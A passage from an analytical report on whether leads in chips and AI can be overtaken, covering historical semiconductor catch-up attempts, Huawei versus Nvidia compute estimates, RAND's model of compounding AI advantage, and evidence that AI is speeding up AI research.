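| Western Europe, memory | 1984 | 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Insolvent |
| Malaysia, foundry | 1985 | 36 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sold cheaply |
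| Taiwan, DRAM | late 1980s | about 20 | Yes, from partners | Yes | Yes | Stayed small |
| China, Projects 908 and 909 | 1990 | 11 | Yes, from partners | Some | No | Turned to foundry work |
| Japan, Elpida | 2000 | 12 | Yes | Yes | No | Bankrupt |
| China, SMIC | 2000 | 26 | Restricted since 2019 | Yes, at first | Yes | About 5 years behind |
| China, lithography | 2002 | 24 | Restricted | No | No | No 7 nm production yet |
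| China, DRAM | 2016 | 10 | Restricted since 2022 | Limited | Yes | 3 to 5 years behind |
| China, flash | 2016 | 10 | Restricted since 2022 | Limited | No | About a year behind in 2025 |
| Rapidus | 2022 | 4 | Yes | Yes | No | AI chips postponed |

Six attempts succeeded, seven failed and five are undecided. All six successes had access to foreign technology and export markets. The two attempts that had to smuggle most of their technology failed, but so did five that could buy or license it. Access to foreign technology therefore looks close to necessary, but it is clearly not sufficient.

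Leaders made mistakes during five of the six successes, but also during five of the seven failures. An attempt that lasts ten years or more will usually overlap with one. The main difference was how close the follower was at the time. TSMC was about a year behind when Intel's 10 nm process ran late, and Samsung was level with Toshiba and NEC when their 4M chips had trouble. Soviet engineers gained nothing when American firms struggled with the 64K chip, because they were several years behind. Siemens was close enough to profit from the trouble with the 4M chip but didn't, because it had chosen the same type of memory cell as Toshiba.

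This suggests that a follower needs foreign technology and enough sales to get within about one generation of the leader, then enough money to stay there until the leader falters. It is hard to test whether sales are a separate cause of success, because a losing firm will always have too few sales.

Thirteen attempts are too few to prove much of this. If access made no difference, the two attempts without it would still both be among the seven failures about 27% of the time (7/13 × 6/12). The table also depends on judgements about which mistakes to count. Counting only those that a follower exploited would have put mistakes in five of the six successes and none of the failures, but it would have exaggerated the evidence by using the result to decide what counts as a mistake.

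The cases are also not independent. Korea rose partly because of a trade agreement that followed Japan's rise. ASML grew by selling to Samsung and TSMC. China's main DRAM maker drew on technology from Qimonda, the company left over from the European attempt. A few events, such as the American decision to share technology with Cold War allies, affected several attempts at once. The 13 finished attempts therefore provide less evidence than 13 independent ones would.

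The Chinese flash memory maker YMTC may provide the best new test of whether catching up requires foreign equipment. It lost its American suppliers in 2022 but was only about a year behind the leaders in 2025. If it takes the lead with mostly Chinese machines, access to foreign equipment will look much less necessary than it does now.

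## Does making good chips close the gap in computing power?

A country's computing power depends on how many chips it has as well as how good they are. China can build the world's fastest supercomputer with its own processors, yet Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

### Ten changes of leader in supercomputers

The TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, comes out twice a year. It ranks machines by how fast they solve a huge set of linear equations, in a test called Linpack. First place has passed from one country to another ten times since 2002:

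| Date | Machine | Country | Speed (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2002 | Earth Simulator | Japan | 0.036 |
| November 2004 | BlueGene/L | United States | 0.071 |
| November 2010 | Tianhe-1A | China | 2.6 |
| June 2011 | K computer | Japan | 8.2 |
| June 2012 | Sequoia | United States | 16 |
| June 2013 | Tianhe-2 | China | 34 |
| June 2018 | Summit | United States | 122 |
| June 2020 | Fugaku | Japan | 416 |
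| June 2022 | Frontier | United States | 1,102 |
| June 2026 | LineShine | China | 2,198 |

The Earth Simulator, which NEC built for climate research, was almost five times as fast as the best American machine, but it remained the world's fastest supercomputer for only about two and a half years. No country has held first place for much more than six years in a row.

The first two Chinese supercomputers to top the TOP500 list relied on American processors. In 2015 the US government stopped Intel from selling its Xeon Phi processors to several Chinese supercomputing centres. The next year Sunway TaihuLight replaced Tianhe-2 at the top of the list, reaching 93 petaflops on processors designed and made in China, according to TOP500 (2016). The list's organisers said the embargo had pushed China to make such chips itself, Fox News reported. The embargo probably sped up the work, but it can't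 have started it, because designing a processor and building a machine around it takes longer than a year, and China already had a supercomputer with home-grown processors in 2011.

The list also leaves out machines that their owners don't enter. *A Deep Dive On China’s “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* (Morgan, 2026) reports that China had two machines faster than 1,000 petaflops in 2021, before the United States had any, and that it let the news leak out but didn't enter them. The American lead from 2022 to 2026 may therefore have existed only on the list.

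### What a record machine leaves out

LineShine has 13,789,440 cores, with 304 on each processor, so it needed 45,360 processors. Nvidia will sell about 130 times that many AI chips in 2026. A chipmaker with poor yields can produce 45,000 good processors if the government pays for the defective ones, but it can't supply a whole country that way.

Linpack also measures the wrong kind of arithmetic for AI. It uses high-precision 64-bit numbers, while AI developers mostly use 16-bit, 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers to save time and memory. On a test that allows lower precision, LineShine came fourth with 7.92 exaflops (7,920 petaflops), according to TOP500 (2026). El Capitan, the American machine that LineShine had displaced, reached 16.7 exaflops, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026).

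An Nvidia H100 can do at most 0.989 petaflops with 16-bit numbers, so LineShine's result equals the peak rate of about 8,000 H100s. Real systems run below their peak, so matching LineShine might take two or three times as many. But Colossus, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI, already had 200,000 AI chips in early 2025, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026). Most cloud companies don't enter their AI systems in the ranking. Jimmy Goodrich, a chip policy specialist, told Reuters that LineShine would not make the top five if they did.

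The number of machines a country has on the Top500 list is also a poor measure of its computing power. In June 2016 China had 167 of the 500 and the United States 165, according to CIO's *'Made in China' dominates Top500 supercomputer list*. By November 2026 China had 18 and the United States 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). China's count fell because its supercomputing centres stopped entering new machines as American export controls tightened, not because its computing power collapsed.

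### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

Production figures are a better guide. In a 2026 study of Huawei, Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips Huawei and Nvidia will each produce this year. It converts the totals into H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak processing rate of one H100.

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
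| Total H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million | 26 |

Total computing power is the number of chips times the performance of each. Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and each performs 6.6 times as well, so Nvidia produces about 26 times as much computing power. It would still produce 6.6 times as much if Huawei matched only the number of chips, and 3.9 times as much if Huawei matched only their performance. Even at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, Huawei produces only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

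Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, can do 2 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, compared with 13.5 for Nvidia's B300. The Ascend 950 has two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while Nvidia's two are about 850 each, close to the largest that chipmakers can print. The difference in silicon area accounts for a factor of roughly 2.1 in performance. The remaining factor of about 3.2 comes from denser transistors, higher clock speeds and better design.

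### Why memory is the bottleneck

Huawei could make more AI chips if it had more HBM. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, had already named HBM as the bottleneck in September 2025, and Huawei's product range now reflects the shortage:

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower DRAM, not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
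| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The 950PR and 950DT have the same processor dies, but the 950PR can move 1.6 terabytes a second to and from memory and the 950DT can move 4. The difference matters most when a model is generating an answer. A chip can process a whole prompt at once, but it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it must read the model's internal numbers from memory again. If those numbers take up 80 gigabytes, the 950DT can read them 50 times a second and the 950PR only 20 times. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for processing prompts and saves its HBM for the 950DT.

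Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the American ban of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that Huawei will depend on smuggling and on two Chinese suppliers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI estimates, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. The study divides that gap into two parts:

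| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, using Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

In 2026 a shortage of memory accounts for almost the whole gap. By 2028 CXMT should have much more HBM capacity, but Nvidia's chips will do far more arithmetic for each gigabyte. Even then, memory will account for slightly more of the gap than chip performance. Chip performance will become the tighter limit only if Chinese HBM output keeps growing quickly after 2028.

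Epoch AI's estimate for 2028 assumes that CXMT will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of that year, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025, and sell Huawei 65% of the HBM it makes. It also assumes that Nvidia will get 44% of the world's HBM, and that Huawei will have enough processor dies and packaging, so that only memory limits its output. Finally, it assumes that CXMT reaches each year's capacity only in December and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. These two timing assumptions cut Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three-quarters. Without them, the gap that year would still be about 50 times, rather than 200.

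Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts Chinese HBM one generation behind, while Epoch AI puts it two behind. If Futurum is right, Huawei's chips could be somewhat better than Epoch AI expects, but Huawei would still be short of memory until CXMT makes a lot more of it.

Epoch AI also tried a much more generous scenario for 2030, in which China's HBM capacity is 18 times its level at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. This calculation is rough because it depends on a Huawei chip with no published specifications.

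### A steady lag and a changing ratio

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The Ascend 950 has about half the 8-bit performance of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Nvidia's B200 came out in late 2024, and Huawei's first chip to approach it should be the Ascend 970 in late 2028.

Meanwhile the performance ratio rises from about 7 to 17.5 in 2027, partly because Nvidia's Rubin chip is 2.6 times as fast as the B300. But release dates also matter:

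| Year | Nvidia's chip | Petaflops (4-bit) | Huawei's chip | Petaflops (4-bit) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | B300 | 13.5 | Ascend 950 | 2 | 6.8 |
| 2027 | Rubin | 35 | Ascend 950 | 2 | 17.5 |
| 2028 | Rubin Ultra | about 38 | Ascend 960 | 4 | about 9.5 |

The 17.5 ratio compares a new Nvidia chip with a Huawei chip near the end of its run. The ratio should fall again when the Ascend 960 replaces the 950 at the end of 2027, so 17.5 is a poor guide to the long-term trend. But Epoch AI says Rubin Ultra could be almost twice as fast as the table shows, which would put the 2028 ratio back at about 18.

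Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, Nvidia's chips would be about 7 times as fast as those of a rival four years behind (2^(4 ÷ 1.43)), which is almost exactly today's gap. For the ratio to stay much above 7 with the same lag, Nvidia would have to improve faster than it has in the past.

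Nvidia's Feynman chips, due in 2028, should use TSMC's A16 process and stack one layer of transistors on another. Huawei plans to stack layers in its phone chips first and in its AI chips only in 2030. It has promised that until then each generation will double performance, which makes a fourfold increase from the Ascend 950 to the 970. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, so the remaining 3.3-fold increase has to come mainly from larger dies or more dies in each package, both of which make a costly failure more likely.

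### Reasons to think the gap is smaller

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, where Huawei is weakest. The Ascend 950DT has half the memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip moves data to and from memory) of the B300. If it sells for $20,000 and the B300 for $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth doubles only about every 3.3 years, so a four-year lag leaves a chip behind by a factor of about 2.3 in bandwidth, compared with 7 in arithmetic. If Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, the total bandwidth of its output rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028, which is still very small but three times the figure for arithmetic that year.

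Huawei also links more chips together. It planned to ship a system of 8,192 chips in late 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. At peak rates the Huawei system would do about 17 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's rack, using 114 times as many chips. Data travelling between distant chips has to share connections and may be delayed, so the benefit depends on keeping related work on nearby chips. Large systems can help a Chinese developer run one big model on weak chips, but they don't increase China's supply of chips. All the 950DTs that Huawei makes in 2026 would fill only 39 of these 8,192-chip systems.

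Software can make a large difference to computing power. In one test, an Nvidia rack generated nearly five times as many tokens with one program as with another. Nvidia's software is much more mature for now, so the real gap is probably wider than hardware specifications suggest. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but went back to Nvidia's when even Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* lists weak software and manufacturing as China's two main obstacles. But the shortage of Nvidia chips gives Chinese developers a strong reason to find and fix the faults in Huawei's software, which could narrow the gap faster than better hardware alone.

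Other Chinese companies, including Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu, also design AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI computing output, so including the others would raise the 2026 total from 0.88 million to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Their growth would partly come at Huawei's expense, because they compete with it for the same Chinese HBM. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers whether SMIC could double its wafer output while Huawei uses advanced packaging to combine smaller dies. That would increase the supply of processors, but Huawei would still need memory for them.

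Imports could narrow the gap much sooner. In December 2025, Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the same peak rate as an H100, so 880,000 of them would equal everything Huawei makes in 2026. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, describes the H200 as the most powerful AI chip ever approved for sale to China and argues for keeping export controls. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change could shrink the gap between Nvidia's best chip and the best one China may buy from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. How much imports narrow the overall gap in computing power depends on how many H200s Washington and Beijing let through.

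Smuggled memory would help less. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as its Chinese suppliers could provide, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Production figures don't include this computing power, and ownership figures count it as belonging to the chips' owners. A Chinese developer may therefore have much more computing power than China's own chip industry could supply. But a developer that rents chips depends on their owner and the owner's government, either of which can suddenly cut off access.

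### Who owns the world's AI computing power

In a 2025 study cited by Tech Wire Asia, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, five times China's 15%. The study covered only systems Epoch AI could identify, so China's share could be higher if it has secret ones.

Epoch AI later estimated that five American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, according to Открытые системы. The American total must be higher, because this figure leaves out smaller American owners. The estimate counts chips by owner rather than location, and these companies have data centres in many countries.

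The five-to-one ratio in installed computing power is far smaller than the 26-to-one ratio between Nvidia's output and Huawei's, mainly because China bought many foreign chips before the controls tightened, and some after. If China had to rely on its own production from now on, the installed ratio would move towards the production ratio.

An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that the American lead probably won't last. It cites the H200 sales and China's electricity supply, since China has more than twice the generating capacity of the United States and is adding to it much faster. Electricity would matter a great deal if China had plenty of chips, but for now it mostly makes it easier for China to run less energy-efficient ones.

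### How long a stock of chips keeps its value

Computing power loses value mainly because newer chips are better. At the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, Nvidia's best new chip does about 4 times as much arithmetic as its best chip from three years earlier, and 11 times as much as its best from five years earlier. Chip prices also double about every five years. Together, these trends imply that arithmetic per dollar doubles roughly every two years, so computing power that cost $40,000 would cost about $10,000 in new chips four years later.

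Old chips can remain useful for much longer than this suggests. In December 2025, according to the Modern War Institute, 18 of the world's 20 largest AI clusters still mainly used the generation of chips that Nvidia launched in 2022. Memory bandwidth improves more slowly than arithmetic, which helps older chips keep up on some tasks. A shortage of new chips also raises the value of old ones. But owners who can't get more electricity have a strong reason to replace chips that still work. Nvidia says Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the generation before it.

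If a leader with five times the follower's stock of computing power stopped buying chips, and the follower's stock doubled every year, the ratio would fall to 2.5 after one year and 1.25 after two, and the follower would pass the leader in the third. If the follower's stock doubled every nine months, as the performance of leading AI supercomputers did between 2019 and 2025, the lead would be gone in 21 months.

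China could not grow that fast on Huawei's chips alone. Suppose Huawei had only Chinese HBM and made about half a million H100-equivalents in 2027, 1 million in 2028 and 4 million in 2029, before reaching 15 million in 2030, the middle of Epoch AI's generous scenario. Its output from 2026 to 2030 would total about 21 million. Nvidia will make 23 million in 2026 alone, so even if its customers bought nothing after that year, Huawei would need until early 2031 to catch up.

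## Could AI make a lead feed on itself?

The strongest reason to think that the history of chips will be a poor guide to AI is that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building new AI systems, while no chip has ever designed its successor. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

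If AI could do all the research, a lead might grow very quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers improvements that cut the computing power needed to run a model. A company that halves that amount can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and they will probably find the next improvement sooner.

A lead could also grow through sales. A company with more users learns more about where its AI fails, and it earns more money to spend on chips. Revenue at the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

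If these loops are strong enough, they could make a lead irreversible.

### RAND's model

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND researcher Tobias Sytsma models a leading and a following economy in a world where AI can do any job a human can. The model tracks five gaps between them:

- **T**, technology: how much each unit of labour, human or AI, can produce
- **D**, deployment: how much AI labour the economy uses
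- **H**, hardware: the chips, data centres and power available to run AI
- **K**, capital: all other machines and buildings
- **Y**, income per person

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, a gap of 1 means the leader has 2.7 times as much, and a gap of 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

The leader begins with a head start that widens the first three gaps for 3 to 24 months and then fades. After that, the gaps follow these equations:

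- **Y = 0.3K + 0.7(T + D)**
- **yearly change in T = λT × T + β × D**
- **yearly change in D = ρ × T + λD × D − τ × (D − H)**
- **yearly change in H = μ × Y + λH × H**

The term with τ applies only when D is larger than H, which means that the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware lead allows. H then replaces D in the equations for technology and income. Sytsma had little evidence for several of the other numbers, so the simulations draw them at random from wide ranges:

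| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| λT | How fast the technology gap grows (positive) or shrinks (negative) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λD | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λH | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
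| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |

λT is negative when the follower catches up by copying, and positive when better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh the copying.

Capital can adjust in two ways. If it adjusts fast, K rises at once to match T + D. If it adjusts slowly, K closes only 7% to 12% of its distance from Y each year. Together with ample or scarce hardware, this gives four cases:

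| | Ample hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capital | Technology and deployment decide whether the lead grows | The lead grows if income buys new hardware fast enough |
| Slow capital | The same condition applies, but the income gap opens later | Technology, hardware and capital all affect one another, with delays |

With ample hardware and a negative λT, the lead grows without limit if:

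**β × ρ > λT × λD**

The left side is the strength of the loop in which better AI leads to wider use and wider use leads to better AI. The right side combines the speeds at which the two gaps would close by themselves. If the right side is larger, the lead shrinks to nothing. Sytsma gives an example of each outcome:

| | "Scaling wall" | "Development flywheel" |
|---|---|---|
| λT and λD | −0.25 each | −0.20 each |
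| β and ρ | 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.90 each |
| β × ρ | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| λT × λD | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| Result | The lead shrinks | The lead grows |

The gaps halve about every four years in the first example and double about every year in the second. Because the gaps are logarithms, doubling a gap squares the ratio. In the second example, a leader that began 10% ahead in both technology and deployment would therefore be more than 20 times ahead in both after five years.

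When hardware is scarce and capital is fast, the condition becomes **β × μ > λT × (λH + μ)**. In the flywheel example, μ is 0.1 and λH is −0.2, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The lead still grows, but the gaps now take about four and a half years to double. There is no condition this simple when hardware is scarce and capital is slow.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma uses the label DEA-100 for a run in which the lead keeps growing and the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. To get there from equality, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. The share of runs that reached this threshold depended on the length of the head start:

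| Head start | Fast capital | Slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

Only 20% to 24% of runs converged, regardless of the size of the head start. In another 16% to 38%, the lead kept growing but did not reach the threshold. After 20 years, the leader's income in these runs averaged 1.3 times the follower's, so a lead can feed on itself for two decades and remain small.

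Of the 2,024 runs that reached DEA-100, 1,942 (96%) had self-improving AI (a positive λT). Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80. The loop between technology and deployment drove only two, because growing use of AI soon ran into a shortage of hardware. According to Sytsma's companion essay, the median time to the threshold was about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it.

These shares result in large part from the ranges used, and they are not probabilities. If λT is positive, the lead always grows, because λD is always negative and the product of the two is then negative. Positive values make up 0.5 of the 0.8-wide range from −0.30 to 0.50, so the lead had to grow in about 62% of runs, whatever the other numbers were.

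The upper limit of 0.5 is a rough guess. Sytsma supposes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the economy, and that a quarter of the gain stays with the leader. This gives an extra growth rate of about 0.53 a year. But this is a fixed bonus for automating first, which the leader would lose once the follower automated its research too. λT has to measure how much the leader speeds up for each unit of lead it already has.

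Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. *Full-stack denial* restricts the leader's access to chips and its ability to build more hardware. *Ecosystem containment* uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries. The table shows how often each policy kept the leader below 100 times the follower's income:

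| Policy | Self-improving AI? | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Yes | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Containment | Yes | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Denial | No | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Containment | No | 10% | 15% | 19% |

With self-improving AI, strong denial succeeded in about 25% of runs if the follower began early, compared with 12% at the fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that the timing of denial matters more than its strength. This conclusion fits self-improving AI better than the other cases, where strong denial worked in 93% of runs even at the fivefold gap and weak denial worked in only 30%.

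The policies may have done poorly against self-improving AI mostly because they were mild. Strong denial lowers λT by 0.06. If positive values of λT are spread evenly up to 0.5, 12% of them are below 0.06, almost exactly the share of cases in which the policy worked. A follower that could copy much faster, and so lower λT by 0.3, would probably do far better.

### The model's assumptions

The lead could still grow even if AI cannot fully replace human labour. An appendix to *Decisive Economic Advantage* relaxes that assumption and finds that adding AI brings diminishing returns as long as humans still do much of the work. When AI and humans contribute equally, this halves the effect of deployment. If it also halved the flywheel's strength, 0.81 would fall to about 0.41, still ten times the strength required for the lead to grow.

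The assumption that the numbers stay constant matters much more. A follower that is far behind has more to copy, so catching up may get easier as the gap widens. Suppose λT is 0.1 when the two are level and falls by 0.05 for every unit of T. If nothing else affects technology, the gap stops growing when T reaches 2, where the leader's technology is about 7.4 times as good as the follower's. Sytsma acknowledges that with a change of this kind, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever. The lead could still last, but a follower that improved its copying could narrow it.

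The model also allows for little technology transfer. It leaves out trade in AI services, engineers moving between countries, and a third country willing to sell to both sides, all of which helped followers in the chip industry. The model can represent their effects only through λT and λD, which stay the same however hard the follower tries until it adopts one of the two policies.

### Why chipmakers' leads did not compound

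In Samsung's memory business, higher sales paid for more factories, a loop much like the one in RAND's model. Four things kept leads like Samsung's from growing without limit.

Chipmakers learned from their rivals' production, and new generations of memory chips made much of the leader's experience obsolete. Both effects exist in AI, but an AI company can also use its best model for research before anyone else has access to it. Chipmakers had no such advantage. Intel's rivals, for example, could buy computers with Intel's best processors and use them to design their own chips.

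Further progress also became harder. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as an elasticity, the percentage change in the flow of further improvements when the technology gets 1% better. Progress speeds up by itself only if that change is more than 1%. In semiconductors it is well below 1%, so chipmakers had to keep expanding research to maintain their pace. Past progress in AI software also falls short of the threshold without help from other feedback loops. But an AI company may be able to expand research by running more copies of a model, whereas chipmakers had to hire and train more people.

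Leaders also made mistakes or changed their minds. Japanese managers chose to invest in other chips, and Intel lost first place even though it was outspending TSMC. RAND's equations leave out such errors, and nothing about AI makes these errors less likely.

Finally, the leader's revenue doesn't always grow fastest, and in AI it hasn't. Todd reports that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, although Anthropic started smaller. Companies can use revenue to buy more computing power, but so far that loop has helped a challenger more than the leader.

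### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Zinner's *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (2026) adds that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, though METR is much less sure of the cause than of the speed-up itself.

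The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. According to a Reuters report relayed by 凤凰网 in *研究称Anthropic模型改进速度接近翻倍，AI加速自身发展* (2026), AI does not yet make highly important contributions on its own to the most critical stages of training.

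Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to each researcher. Part of the progress comes from training with more computing power, so better methods must be arriving about two to three times as fast. Finding those methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must be working 4 to 9 times as fast (2² to 3²). The easiest ideas also run out sooner, which brings the estimate to about 10 times.

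This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in an informal survey, but METR considers the survey unreliable. Cotra's result also depends heavily on giving researchers' work and experiments equal weight. If researchers' work counted for two-thirds and experiments for one-third, the range before the final adjustment would be about 3 to 5.

Faster research does not by itself make a lead grow without limit. Suppose AI capability doubles every year and the follower is one year behind, so the leader is twice as capable. The leader's AI then becomes good enough to double the speed of the leader's research, so its capability starts to quadruple each year. After a year, the leader is four times as capable as the follower. But by then the follower's AI has reached the level at which the leader sped up. If the follower's research also doubles in speed, the leader stays four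 times as capable and one year ahead. The ratio would keep growing only if research kept accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9%, but they think it is rising. They published this in September, seven weeks before METR's assessment, and left out the loop from revenue to computing power, which they expect to work more slowly.

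*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This makes the 9% estimate look somewhat dated, but a doubled pace is not enough to show that the effect has passed 15%.

The speed-up could also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI may improve some parts of training much more than others. If two stages each use half of the computing power and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls by just under half. Further progress then depends on the other stage.

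AI is probably weakest at choosing what to investigate and judging the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and the study does not rule out large gains from AI that works under human direction.

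Even strong acceleration at Anthropic would not show that its rivals are falling behind, because they may be speeding up too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July. According to FutureSearch, Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists Google's own thresholds as not reached. This may be a sign that Anthropic is ahead, but each company defines its thresholds differently.

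### How AI could help followers

Followers can use AI to catch up, including on the machines that China has found hardest to copy. The AI Futures Project notes that EUV lithography machines rely on millions of lines of code, which today's coding agents could help write. Better simulations could replace some physical tests, and automated laboratories could run the rest faster.

Physical work limits how much time AI can save. Suppose China would otherwise need 12 years to get from its EUV prototype to commercial production, with software and simulation taking 40% of that time. If AI made this part five times as fast, and the tasks had to be done one after another, the total would fall to about 8 years. Even if AI did the software and simulation instantly, more than seven years of work on mirrors, light sources and factory trials would remain.

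AI may help followers more than leaders in one respect, because its clearest gains so far are on well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check, and followers have more of these. An engineer copying an existing machine knows that the design can work and what performance to expect, while ASML's engineers have to decide what to build next. But a published design does not show how a factory raised its yield, so AI cannot learn this from the design.

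A follower in AI can also do its research with models that the leader sells to the public, so the leader's research advantage depends on how much better its private models are than the ones its rivals can use, and on how long it keeps those models private.

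## How quickly are leads in AI models matched, and is the frontier narrowing?

Leads in AI models have been much shorter than leads in chips. SMIC is about five years behind TSMC, and Huawei's AI chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's. But *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best AI model that anyone could download on 3 December 2026, a Chinese one, 93 days behind the best American model. In April, CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, found a longer lag of about eight months for another leading Chinese model.

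The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so anyone with enough chips can run it. A *closed* model is available only as a service. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the gap between open and closed models is much the same as the gap between Chinese and American models.

Raschka compared the date each open-weight model's weights were released with the first date on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models.

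| Open-weight model | Country | Weights published | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | December 2026 | 175 days |

A model's lag is shortest on the day it comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was 64 days behind on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. If Kimi K3 had remained the best open-weight model for the roughly 100 days before K3.1 Pro replaced it, its lag would have grown from 95 days to 195 and averaged 145.

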